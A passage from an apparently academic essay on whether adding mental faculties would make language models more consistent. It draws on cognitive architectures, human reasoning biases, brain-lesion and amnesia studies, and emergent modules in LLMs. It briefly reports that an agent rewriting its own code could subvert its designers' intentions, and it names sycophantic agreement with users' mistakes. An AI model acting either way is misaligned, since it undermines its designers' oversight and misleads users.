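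The other rival view is that almost no designed structure is necessary. In a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that using more computation has mattered most in AI over the long run. Some readers conclude that general intelligence will arise from larger networks and more data alone, although Buckner thinks they misread the essay. If those readers are right, consistency might also improve without any added faculties, as rule-following did among the customer-service agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

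Rushing and Herrmann (2025), in *Review of Cameron J. Buckner's From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, complain that Buckner never states the DoGMA precisely enough for researchers to derive testable predictions. They suggest he should have used Marcus's formula or, better, devised his own. The complaint seems fair. Buckner doesn't say, for example, how much more information a network must share within itself than with other networks to count as a module. Without a threshold, a critic and a defender could disagree about whether the same trained model has any modules.

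### Two lists of faculties for AI

Two recent frameworks for measuring general AI each list ten abilities, but they divide up the mind quite differently.

| Ability | *A Definition of AGI* (2025) | Burnell and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Three entries: working memory, long-term storage, long-term retrieval | One entry, with learning as a separate one |
| Attention | Mentioned under reasoning and working memory | Own entry |
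| Planning | Part of reasoning | Part of executive functions |
| Metacognition | No entry | Own entry |
| Imagination | No entry | No entry, though mental images come under generation |
| Understanding other people | Part of reasoning | Own entry |
| Mathematics | Own entry | No entry |
| Speed | Own entry | Left out, because it depends partly on hardware |

The differences come largely from the methods. *A Definition of AGI* takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by analysing people's scores on many different tests. If people who do well on one test also tend to do well on another, the two tests probably measure the same ability. This method relies on differences between people, so it could not find a faculty that everyone had to the same degree. Gall also used differences between people to count faculties, and Fodor calls this a departure from earlier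 writers, who used faculties to describe what people have in common. Burnell and colleagues drew on a wider range of research, including brain imaging and studies of patients. They call their list a starting point, and think it likely that some parts of human cognition will turn out to be irrelevant to AI.

Neither list has an entry for consistency. The closest entry in *A Definition of AGI* is "personalization adherence", which means remembering a user's rules, preferences and corrections and applying them consistently without a reminder. It comes under long-term memory storage, where GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero. Burnell and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how willingly it takes risks, and leave tendencies out of their list. But consistency is partly a tendency. A model that works out the correct answer in its reasoning trace and then agrees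 with the user's mistake is able to answer correctly. A system could therefore score above most people on all ten faculties and still agree with users' mistakes.

A list of abilities also doesn't show how they affect one another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects that *A Definition of AGI* treats intelligence as a flat checklist in which each ability is worth ten points. A system that scores 90 percent on speed and zero on long-term storage gets nine points from the two together, although a system that retains nothing between sessions hardly seems generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) similarly argues that a measure should reward adequacy across all the abilities, because in people an extreme weakness in one area usually impairs the rest. GPT-5's ten scores have an ordinary average of 57 percent, but their geometric mean, the tenth root of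 their product, is zero because one of the scores is zero.

Even so, a better average would show only that a weak memory matters, not how memory affects reasoning or what happens when the two conflict.

### One decision in Soar, ACT-R and CoALA

An old objection to faculties is that they explain nothing. Leibniz complained that attributing remembering to a faculty of memory only describes it again. The ancient physician Galen had said that writers call a cause a faculty when they don't know its true nature. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the modern reply that a theory can specify what a faculty computes, by what steps and from what information. Cognitive architectures are the most detailed attempts to do this for the whole mind.

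Two of the best known cognitive architectures are Soar, which dates from the early 1980s, and ACT-R. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that they have similar structures but different aims. Researchers designed ACT-R to model human behaviour and Soar to build general AI agents.

Suppose an agent built on Soar must decide whether to refund an airline ticket. Its working memory holds the goal of settling the request and facts such as the type of ticket and the date. Its procedural memory holds if-then rules. One rule might propose approving the refund if the ticket is flexible, and another might propose refusing it if the deadline has passed. Soar finds the rules whose conditions match working memory, collects their proposals, ranks them with further rules and picks the best. It then carries out the chosen action, which may change working memory or send a command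 to the outside world. According to *Score* (2023), Soar's rules can suggest actions and add information to working memory, but only a chosen action can modify what is already there.

If Soar's rules rank approving and refusing equally, or no rule proposes anything, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it. It might retrieve the airline's policy from semantic memory, which stores facts, or a similar case from episodic memory, which stores the agent's past experiences. It can then save the result as a new rule, a process called chunking, so that it makes the same decision directly in the next such case.

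Soar's rules specify when the agent consults its memory and what it does when its proposals conflict, which no list of faculties does. They also make the agent fairly consistent. Five identical requests match the same rules and get the same answer, unless the agent has learned something in between or its rules leave the choice to chance. But people have to write many of the rules in advance, and the rules apply only to situations that someone can describe in logical terms. A program must first turn a customer's message into symbols. If it turned "Friday morning" and "Friday AM" into different symbols, different rules would match and the inconsistency would return.

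ACT-R has less consistency built in. Each fact in its memory has a level of activation, which rises when the agent uses the fact and fades with time. Leaving aside the influence of context, the activation is

B = ln(Σⱼ tⱼ^(−d)),

where tⱼ is the time since the j-th use and d is usually 0.5. Suppose that the agent used the current refund policy one hour ago and four hours ago, and used an outdated version once, nine hours ago. The current policy has an activation of ln(1 + 0.5) = 0.41, and the outdated one has ln(0.33) = −1.10. ACT-R then adds random noise. The chance of retrieving each version follows the same kind of formula as the choice of tokens in a language model, with the amount of noise in place of the temperature. At a setting of 0.5, the agent retrieves the current policy about 95 percent of the time and the outdated one about 5 percent of the time.

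The noise is there because people's memories vary in this way. An accurate copy of human memory would therefore include some of the variation that the faculty proposal is supposed to remove, so making an agent more human-like does not necessarily make it more consistent.

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA) adapts Soar's design to language models. In CoALA, working memory is data that the scaffold keeps between calls to the model, such as the customer's message and the current goal. Semantic memory might hold the refund policy, and episodic memory the records of earlier refunds. Procedural memory consists of the model's weights and the agent's code. CoALA allows an agent to rewrite its own code, but the paper describes this as riskier than writing to the other memories because it could introduce bugs or let the agent subvert its designers' intentions.

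To decide on the refund, the agent retrieves the policy, and perhaps some earlier cases, into working memory. The scaffold builds a prompt from part of that memory. The language model proposes one or more actions and may also evaluate them, and the agent's code selects one. The agent then approves or refuses the refund, adds the outcome to working memory, may save it to episodic memory, and starts the next cycle. Many agents leave out some of these stages. Neither ReAct (2022) nor Tree of Thoughts (2023) had long-term memory, and only Tree of Thoughts compared alternatives.

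CoALA treats the language model as a replacement for Soar's rules. A rule rewrites one string of symbols as another, and a language model similarly extends a prompt X with a continuation Y, but with probability P(Y | X). Engineers no longer have to write thousands of rules. However, if the model both proposes and evaluates the actions, the wording of the request and the randomness of sampling can affect each step, a problem that Soar's rules avoided. The architecture determines when the agent calls the model, but it doesn't determine whether the model's answers agree.

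CoALA also leaves out two mechanisms that let past decisions shape later ones in the older architectures. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) notes that CoALA prescribes no formal equivalent of chunking and relies mainly on prompts where ACT-R uses activation formulas.

*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) argues that CoALA names semantic and episodic memory without giving them different rules for updating or forgetting. A fact should stay until better evidence replaces it, whereas the record of an event should fade unless the agent turns it into a lasting habit. In the refund example, a new policy should replace the old one. If the agent adds the new policy without removing the old one, it may later retrieve either, which makes its memory a source of inconsistency. By Buckner's standard, a module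 has a distinctive operation, so CoALA's semantic and episodic stores look more like one module with two labels.

### Whether the traditional list is the right one

Some philosophers doubt that the traditional faculties are separate. Buckner cites Christopher Mole, who argues that attention is a mode of the other faculties, and Felipe De Brigard, who argues that memory and imagination are two aspects of one faculty. Gall had similarly regarded attention, memory and imagination as ways in which a basic power, such as musical talent, operates.

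Buckner is willing to revise the list of faculties and thinks debates about it could be a sign of healthy progress. But which faculties belong on the list affects what engineers should build. If memory and imagination are one faculty, a single module might help with both unstable identity and poor planning, which Buckner's essay attributes to the absence of different faculties. If attention is only a way other parts work, engineers can't add it as a separate part.

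The neuroscientist Luiz Pessoa goes further and recommends giving up the traditional categories. According to Buckner, Pessoa objects that they come from folk psychology, the everyday way of talking about minds, and lack convincing empirical support. Buckner replies that he treats faculties as solutions to computational problems. He thinks computer scientists have discovered by experiment that systems made of neural networks need features like separate memories and control of attention to make decisions efficiently and flexibly in difficult environments.

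This is a reasonable defence of building faculties into machines, since a device can be useful whether or not the brain contains anything like it. But it makes the human example less important to the argument. If the case for faculties rests on engineering results, then showing that they cure inconsistency requires results about consistency, not just efficiency and flexibility. A flexible agent might even be less consistent, if it finds a new way of doing a task each time.

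Such results were scarce in 2023. Buckner acknowledges that most network models inspired by faculties had added only one or two faculties, and none had all of them. Soar and ACT-R had combined many parts for decades, but they had gaps too. In 2017 John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, who had worked on these and similar systems, proposed a standard model of the mind based on what the architectures had in common. They listed metacognition, emotion, mental imagery and the distinction between semantic and episodic memory among the things it did not yet cover.

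## Whether faculties are what makes people consistent

The first two premises of the faculty proposal are that people are more consistent than language models and that general faculties make them so. Psychologists have studied the first premise by giving people the same choice or argument in different forms. Evidence for the second comes mainly from patients with brain damage, because if a faculty keeps people consistent, losing it should make them inconsistent.

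### Unstable preferences

People contradict themselves even about what they like. In a preference reversal, for instance, someone chooses one bet over another but puts a higher price on the bet they turned down.

Another sign of unstable preferences is a choice cycle. Someone who picks a Rolo over a Bounty and a Bounty over a Mars should also pick the Rolo over the Mars. If they pick the Mars, the three choices form a cycle, and economists call them intransitive. The three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so someone choosing at random would produce a cycle 25 percent of the time.

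Enkavi, Weber and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence for hippocampal dependence of value-based decisions*, asked 30 healthy adults to choose between pairs of candy bars. The adults' choices were intransitive 2.75 percent of the time, compared with 0.14 percent when they judged which of two numbers was larger. Their preferences were much less consistent than their number judgments, but still far from random.

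People choose less consistently when the options are close in value. Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, offered 20 healthy adults pairs of artworks, chocolate brands and gambles selected to be about equally attractive. In 5.7 percent of choices, people picked the option that ranked lower in their own choices overall. The two studies count inconsistency differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. *Cognitive Fatigue Destabilizes Economic Decision Making Preferences and Strategies* reports that mental fatigue also makes people's attitudes to risk and their ways of choosing more variable.

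### Believable conclusions

The subject matter of a problem changes how people handle its logic, which is called a content effect. For example, it doesn't follow from "all flowers have petals" and "all roses have petals" that all roses are flowers, since other things might have petals too. Many people accept the argument anyway because they know that roses are flowers. This kind of content effect is called belief bias.

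*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) reproduces the results of a classic 1983 experiment in which the psychologist Jonathan Evans and his colleagues asked people whether arguments about cigarettes and addictive things were valid. The table gives the share who said yes.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
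| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

The two invalid arguments had exactly the same form, but people accepted the believable one more than eleven times as often.

Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants and found no general tendency for people to reason better when a conclusion is unbelievable, although the figures above seem to show one, since only then did people distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones. A believable conclusion made people readier to call any argument valid, but it did not usually change how well they told valid arguments from invalid ones, though this varied with their reasoning ability. If so, people can have a stable ability to recognise valid arguments and still give inconsistent answers.

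Content matters at least as much in the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. To test the rule, you must turn over the D and the 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break it. Most people choose the D but are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. They do far better when the cards represent drinkers and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, although the logic is the same. Expertise helps, but academic mathematicians still solved the abstract version less than half the time.

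### The same effects in language models

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave new versions of these problems to people and to language models, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. On simple inferences about size, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both did well and content made no significant difference to accuracy. On syllogisms, both tended to call an invalid argument valid when its conclusion was believable. On the Wason task, people did not score significantly above chance overall. The slowest 15 percent, who spent more than 80 seconds on a problem, did better than chance on realistic rules but not on abstract ones. The models were generally more accurate than people on this task, but they also did better with realistic rules.

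The models also resembled people on individual problems, tending to be less confident about the inferences and syllogisms that took people longer. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the models may have copied human mistakes from their training text, or that both people and models may have learned to rely on content because most of what they encounter is familiar and believable.

Content effects also bear on premise 2, because psychologists have used them as evidence for separate mental systems. On one popular theory, a fast, intuitive system produces the believable answer and a slow, deliberate one works out the logical answer. Some AI researchers conclude that language models have only the first system and need the second added. Lampinen and colleagues reply that a single network gave both kinds of answer, depending on the context. On the size problems, a few worked examples took Chinchilla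 from heavily biased answers to almost perfect ones. They suggest that a model may have learned some way to settle conflicts between intuitive and logical answers. They add that in people this kind of control seems to depend on frontal brain regions outside the language areas. Giving both biased and logical answers is therefore weak evidence that a person has two separate systems, although brain research may provide better evidence.

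More recent models differ from people in new ways. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) tested models on problems where formal logic and everyday interpretation give different answers. For example, "some students passed" suggests in everyday speech that not all did, but in logic it doesn't. Models trained to reason before answering leaned towards the formal answer, while the others leaned towards the everyday one. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models the Wason task and found no evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to look only for cases that support a rule. The models' choices mostly fitted a simpler habit of picking whatever the rule mentions, with some exceptions among reasoning models.

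Belief bias persists in at least some small models. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition with 960 syllogisms that marked systems down if believable content swayed their answers. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a paper from one entrant, found a strong content effect in the small model Qwen 3 4B. The model was more useful when it only translated arguments into formulas and a separate program handled the logic.

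Reasoning does not remove every bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) compared reasoning models from four families with similar models that answered directly. On 30 problems designed to reveal cognitive biases, the reasoning models were no less biased in any family. Most errors went in the opposite direction to the usual human ones, as though the models were overcorrecting. The exception was anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls an estimate towards it.

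### The flattering comparison

Buckner calls it "anthropofabulation" when we judge machines or animals against an exaggerated picture of human abilities. If a model fails the abstract Wason task, someone might conclude that it can't reason, without noticing that most people fail too.

People probably overrate their own consistency, since they tend to flatter themselves in general. *Preserved Self-Evaluation in Amnesia Supports Access to the Self through Introspective Computation* (Juskenaite, Quinette and colleagues, 2016) cites evidence that mentally healthy people tend to rate themselves above others on many desirable traits, and that other people don't share this opinion.

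With this correction, premise 1 fails for logical consistency. People accept an argument about one subject and reject an argument of the same form about another, and the newer reasoning models are, if anything, more likely than people to judge by the form. For a similar reason, the premise is doubtful for consistency under rewording. Giving the Wason task a cover story about drinking changes more than the wording, but people's answers change even though the correct method stays the same.

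The evidence supports the premise better for preferences. Healthy adults' choices between candy bars were close to transitive, whereas the models that Yang and colleagues tested usually gave up their preferences when a user argued against them. But nobody argued with the people, or offered the models the same pair of options many times without pressure. A fair comparison would put both people and models through both tests.

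The strongest remaining candidate is steadiness of character. Friends and relatives can usually describe what someone is like, and they expect the description to still be accurate next month.

### Damage to the frontal lobes

The ventromedial frontal lobe is in the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Its activity rises and falls with how much a person values an option, whether a snack or a sum of money. In 2007 the neuroscientists Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported that patients with damage there made more cyclical choices than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobe. A natural interpretation was that the patients had lost the ability to make rational choices.

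Yu and colleagues point out that a patient's choices can form a cycle for two reasons. The patient might reliably prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, in which case no ranking explains the choices. Or the patient might have a ranking that changes from moment to moment. Counting cycles doesn't show which reason applies.

To separate the two, the researchers tested 13 patients with ventromedial damage, 10 with other frontal damage and the 20 healthy adults. Each person made the same ten choices among five items 15 times, in each of the three categories. If every choice follows some ranking, even one that varies, then for any three items

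P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

For example, someone who picks A over B 80 percent of the time and B over C 80 percent of the time has to pick A over C at least 60 percent of the time. A patient who reliably preferred C to A would break the rule.

None of the 13 patients significantly violated this rule in any category. The healthy adults violated it in 5 of 60 tests, mostly with gambles, but about three violations could arise by chance. The patients did vacillate more. One chose his or her favourite artwork over the second favourite only 60 percent of the time. In a decision model in which evidence for each option builds up to a threshold, the estimated noise was 0.12 for these patients and 0.09 for healthy adults.

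In a separate set of choices that each person made only once, patients with ventromedial damage went against their own ranking 9.9 percent of the time, and healthy adults did so 5.7 percent of the time. The rate for patients with other frontal damage was 9.1 percent, so this study did not confirm that the effect is specific to ventromedial damage. *Economic and social values in the brain*, a review of such patients, describes the inconsistency as small and notes that researchers do not always find it.

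This modestly supports premise 2. An intact ventromedial frontal lobe seems to make preferences steadier, but people with damage there still have preferences and choose by them. Yu and colleagues conclude that several brain regions contribute to valuing things, and that others can partly compensate when one fails. The evidence would fit the faculty proposal better if a single module did the valuing and losing it were disastrous.

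Researchers could apply the same test to language models by asking them to make the same choices many times. If a model's choices varied but still satisfied the rule, it would resemble these patients, and the variation might be noise around a set of preferences. If its choices broke the rule, it might have no preferences for a new module to stabilise.

### Damage to the hippocampus

The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, is essential for forming memories of events. Enkavi and colleagues compared 30 healthy adults with 31 epilepsy patients who had hippocampal damage and 30 epilepsy patients with damage outside the temporal lobe. The hippocampal patients' choices were intransitive 6.07 percent of the time, but only 0.5 percent when they compared numbers. The other patients' choices were intransitive 3.37 percent of the time, and the healthy adults' 2.75 percent. Among the 16 hippocampal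 patients with suitable scans, those with more damage were more inconsistent.

The evidence is against the idea that the patients were inconsistent because they forgot their earlier choices. If people avoided cycles by remembering what they had chosen, they should have produced fewer cycles as the session went on, and they did not. Choices that were further apart were more likely to form a cycle, but this effect was no stronger in the hippocampal patients. Carelessness doesn't explain the difference either, since these patients took longer over their choices than the others.

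Enkavi and colleagues think people work out how much they want something partly from past experience of it, and that damage to the hippocampus makes this process noisier. Someone deciding between a Rolo and a Mars, for example, might recall how each tastes. The patients' results matched those of a simulated chooser for whom about 30 percent of each option's value was random. But choosing between candy bars was harder than comparing numbers, and the researchers accept that the patients may simply have had trouble with difficult choices.

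Bakkour, Palombo and colleagues (2019), in *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions*, used a better-matched control task. Six patients with amnesia and 14 healthy adults rated snacks and then chose between them. They also judged whether a cloud of flickering dots was more blue or more yellow. The patients judged the dots as well and as quickly as the healthy adults. They took almost twice as long to choose between snacks, and their choices agreed less closely with their own ratings, although they still usually chose the snack they had rated higher. Bakkour and colleagues suggest that the patients tried to deliberate with a mechanism that no longer worked, and then relied on a cruder sense of what they liked.

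These studies support the claim that memory helps keep preferences consistent, but not in the way most engineers mean when they give an agent a memory. An agent that saves its previous answers can look them up and repeat them. The patients' trouble did not come from losing a record of their answers, so giving them one would not restore what they had lost. And despite the damage to their hippocampus, the patients still made choices much closer to a healthy person's than to random ones.

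### Character without memory

Some philosophers, going back to John Locke, have held that memory makes someone the same person over time. Buckner similarly links the unstable identity of language models to their lack of memory. Some cases of severe amnesia can be used to test this idea.

The best-known case is K.C., who lost the ability to recall any event from his life after a motorcycle accident in 1981. According to *Memory as Social Glue*, the accident also changed him from an extroverted thrill-seeker into a quiet and reserved person. More than ten years later, he rated himself on a list of traits. Juskenaite and colleagues report that his ratings resembled his mother's description of his personality at that point rather than before the accident. He knew he was reserved without being able to remember any occasion on which he had been.

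Other patients show a similar pattern. W.J., a student with temporary amnesia after a head injury, could not recall her first six months at university, but her description of what she had been like there agreed with the one she gave after her memory returned. D.B., whose heart had stopped, could not recall any event from his life and had also lost some general knowledge. His ratings of himself matched his daughter's ratings of him, but his ratings of her did not match her ratings of herself.

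People therefore don't seem to need memories of events to know their own character. This leaves two possible explanations. One is that people store a summary such as "I am punctual" as a fact, separately from memories of the events behind it. The psychologist Stanley Klein and his colleagues favour this view, and it fits the case of K.R., a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Her personality had changed, but she described herself as she used to be, apparently because she could no longer update what she knew about herself. *Klein and Loftus's model of trait self-knowledge* contrasts her with K.C., whose general knowledge was largely intact and who did update his knowledge of himself.

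Juskenaite and colleagues propose a different explanation, introspective computation. A patient who wants to know whether he is independent imagines having a problem and notices whether he is inclined to ask for help. He needs no stored information about himself, because the disposition that guides his behaviour also guides his imagination. They admit that nobody has run the decisive test, which would be to question patients immediately after their personality changes, before they could have learned about the change.

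There is also evidence on the other side. *Retrograde amnesia abolishes the self-reference effect in anterograde memory* (Stendardi, De Luca and colleagues, 2023) describes S.G., who lost his memories of the past after his brain was short of oxygen and was less certain than other people about his own traits. But *Sameness and the self* cites several studies in which amnesic patients still felt they were the same person.

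These are single cases, and they mostly concern what patients believe about themselves, not whether they behave consistently. K.R.'s case shows how much the two can differ, because her description of herself was consistent with her past but wrong about her present. An agent with an outdated file about its own character could make the same mistake.

If character depends mainly on dispositions, a language model may need less memory than Buckner supposes. Its weights stay the same between conversations, so they could in principle give it a stable character even if it remembered none of them. Its identity would then be unstable because its dispositions vary too much with the prompt, and a record of past conversations wouldn't fix that. But K.C. still had his general knowledge, working memory and executive function, so his case suggests only that a stable identity doesn't depend on one kind of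 memory. It doesn't show that people could have a stable identity without the faculties he kept.

### Testing an architecture against brain scans

Brain damage reveals what one part contributes, but according to premise 2, the parts also form an architecture. Researchers can test this claim using the Common Model of Cognition, which Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed in 2017 as a standard model of the mind. The model has five components: perception, action, working memory, long-term memory and procedural memory. Working memory exchanges information with all the others, and perception also connects directly to action.

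Sibert, Hake and Stocco (2022), in *The Structured Mind at Rest*, compared this arrangement with six alternatives, using brain scans of 168 people lying still with no task. Each component corresponded to a set of brain regions. In three of the alternatives, one component was a hub through which all the others had to communicate: working memory, procedural memory or long-term memory. The other three were hierarchies in which information travelled in stages from perception to action, with procedural memory at a different stage in each.

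The researchers described the changing activity of the regions by the equation

dy/dt = Ay + Cx,

where y is the activity of the five components, A gives the strength of the connections between them, and Cx is the influence of outside inputs. Each architecture allows some connections in A and sets the rest to zero. Since there was no task to supply inputs, the researchers used slow waves of several frequencies instead. They then fitted each architecture to the scans and compared how well it explained them, with a penalty for complexity.

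The Common Model fitted best, with the scans more than 10²⁵⁰ times as probable under it as under any rival. The ratio is so large because the method multiplies the evidence from 168 people, and a ratio of about 31 per person would produce it. A second analysis, which allowed different architectures to suit different people, gave the Common Model a 96.4 percent probability of being the one of the seven that suits the most people. An earlier study had found that it also fitted best while people performed tasks, and the connection strengths at rest were very similar to those during tasks.

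Sibert and colleagues say only that the winning architecture is the best of those they have tried. Their perception component included only vision, and all the architectures left out large parts of the brain, including networks that other researchers associate with attention. The winning architecture also differs from the version with working memory as the hub only in the direct connection between perception and action.

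The result supports part of premise 2, since it suggests that the brain has a lasting arrangement of parts that works across different activities. But the study did not measure consistency. To connect this arrangement to consistency, researchers would have to show, for example, that people whose brains fit the Common Model more closely also contradict themselves less.

### Consistency from outside the head

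People also get help from their surroundings. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, cite a study in which about 9 percent of people solved the Wason task alone, compared with 70 percent of those who discussed it in groups. The improvement came mainly from exchanging arguments. Someone who picks the wrong card has to defend the choice to the others, and may find they have no good argument for it.

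Discussion works less well when everyone makes the same mistake. Massolo and colleagues gave eight syllogisms to 239 Argentinian students, half of them working alone and half in groups of three to five. The groups did slightly better, averaging 6.07 correct answers compared with 5.70, but showed no significant reduction in belief bias. On the two invalid arguments with believable conclusions, they did worse than individuals, averaging 0.99 correct answers compared with 1.22. Perhaps group members were not inclined to object to a conclusion they all knew was true.

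Habit is another likely source of consistency. Someone who buys the same coffee every morning doesn't have to compare the options again or remember yesterday's choice. Bakkour and colleagues note that simple associations between an object and its value do not seem to depend on the hippocampus, which may be why their amnesic patients still mostly chose the snacks they liked. Written notes can also keep people consistent, as when a shopkeeper with a poor memory charges every customer the same price because it is on a label.

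Other people also hold you to what you say. If you promise to help a friend move house and then deny it, the friend will remember even if you don't, and may not trust you again. You can't undo this by starting a new conversation, because you have one body and one reputation. A language model usually talks to each user separately, and a user who dislikes its answer can delete the exchange and try again. People might contradict themselves more often if they could be restarted in the same way.

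It is hard to say how much of human consistency comes from these sources, because healthy adults have both their faculties and their surroundings. K.C. had lost a major kind of memory but still had one body and a family who knew him. A chatbot with an excellent memory module but no lasting relationships would be in nearly the opposite position, so we can't infer from K.C.'s case how consistent it would be.

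## Modules that form inside language models without being designed

Premise 3 of the faculty proposal can mean that language models have no distinct parts for different mental tasks. Engineers don't build separate parts for grammar or arithmetic into a transformer, whose layers all have much the same structure. But training might produce such parts.

Chemla and Nefdt (2024), in *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, explain how one network could contain several smaller ones. If one network is best at one task and another is best at a second, an engineer could join them into a larger network, with a mechanism that sends each input to the right half. The result would perform both tasks, although the two halves never interact. Modern models are large enough to contain many such subnetworks, so one model's ability to do many tasks is not evidence that it does them all in the same way. Chemla and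 Nefdt add that this makes it hard to show that any large network lacks modules. Researchers can make progress on this question through ablation, which means disabling some of a model's neurons and seeing which abilities suffer.

### Language and thought

People rely on different parts of the brain for language and for other kinds of thinking, according to *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024). A set of brain areas called the language network becomes active when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a computer program or work out what someone else is thinking. Some people who have lost nearly all their language after a stroke, a condition called global aphasia, can still play chess, solve arithmetic problems and cope with complex social situations.

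Mahowald and colleagues distinguish two kinds of competence. Formal competence is getting the language itself right, such as knowing to say "the dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep". Functional competence is using language to get things done, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. They judged that the models of the time had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. They argued that a model that used language as people do might need separate mechanisms for the two. Engineers could build in this separation, or it could emerge during training.

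Models now reason far better than the ones Mahowald and colleagues discussed. If the researchers were right, the better models should have developed this kind of division.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for modules that had formed without being designed. They gave 46 tasks to six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters (weights), including Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral Large. The tasks covered language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each of these four domains with its own network in the human brain. All three kinds of reasoning belong to what Mahowald and colleagues call functional competence.

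Each task consists of minimal pairs, two versions of a problem that differ in one respect and have different answers. One pair is "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", with the answers 101 and 102. In a pair from the social domain, the model has to say how Ali feels after reading either "Ali just won the competition" or "Ali just lost the competition".

To find the neurons that matter for a task, the researchers used attribution patching. This method estimates how much the model's answer would change if a neuron had the activation, or level of activity, that it has on the other version of the problem. The score of neuron i is

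attributionᵢ = (zᵢ original − zᵢ alternative) × ∂L/∂zᵢ,

where z is the neuron's activation and L is the model's preference for the original answer over the alternative one. The last factor, the gradient, is the rate at which L changes with the neuron's activation.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 on "86 + 15" and 0.5 on "86 + 16", and each extra unit of activation raises the model's preference for 101 over 102 by 0.4. The neuron's score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. Another neuron might respond very differently to the two problems but have no effect on the answer, so its gradient and score would be zero. The method only approximates each neuron's effect, because it treats the effect as linear, but it scores every neuron at once instead of testing millions of them separately.

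Han and colleagues added up the scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then measured the overlap between two tasks A and B as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

The average overlap was 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. If each task has 2,000 top neurons, two tasks in the same domain share about 460 of them on average, and two tasks in different domains share about 120. A program that sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone nearly reproduced the four domains. Its agreement with them was 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

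Overlap doesn't prove that the neurons do anything, so the researchers also intervened on them. They took the top neurons for one task, such as solving simple equations, and ran the model on another, such as addition. While the model processed "86 + 15", they set those neurons to the activations they have on "86 + 16". If addition depends on the same neurons as solving equations, the model's answer should shift from 101 towards 102.

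Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. The table gives the results for each domain.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within domain | Accuracy loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
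| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Formal reasoning raises the average of 25.9 points considerably, because it has the most tasks and so accounts for about two thirds of the within-domain pairs. Counting the four domains equally gives about 19 points. The evidence for a social module is the weakest, since the difference between its two accuracy losses was not statistically significant.

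In a separate demonstration, Han and colleagues asked one model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they disabled its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. Disabling its physics neurons instead left its English good, but it incorrectly wrote that the heated band would return more closely to its original length. Neuropsychologists look for the same pattern in patients, because two abilities that can each fail without the other probably depend on different parts.

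### Whether the tasks explain the result

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary. The physical tasks mention objects and materials, for instance, while the social ones mention people and feelings. Perhaps the models grouped the tasks by topic without having separate parts for reasoning about each domain.

Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. It got both versions of a problem right 77 percent of the time on the language tasks, but only 3 to 9 percent of the time in the reasoning domains. The reasoning scores were below the 25 percent expected from random guessing because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning. If topic alone produced the four groups, they should have appeared in GPT-2 too, since it can represent the meanings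 of social and physical words.

This fits the idea that capable models need separate mechanisms, though GPT-2 also differs from the others in size and training. Han and colleagues leave open how far modularity improves performance, but suggest that it stops computations from interfering with one another. Understanding a single page of a detective novel may require logic, physics and a grasp of people's motives. If these used the same neurons, training on one kind of problem could damage what the network has learned about another. The brain might also divide its work to save energy, but language models lack this pressure because training does not penalise them for using more neurons.

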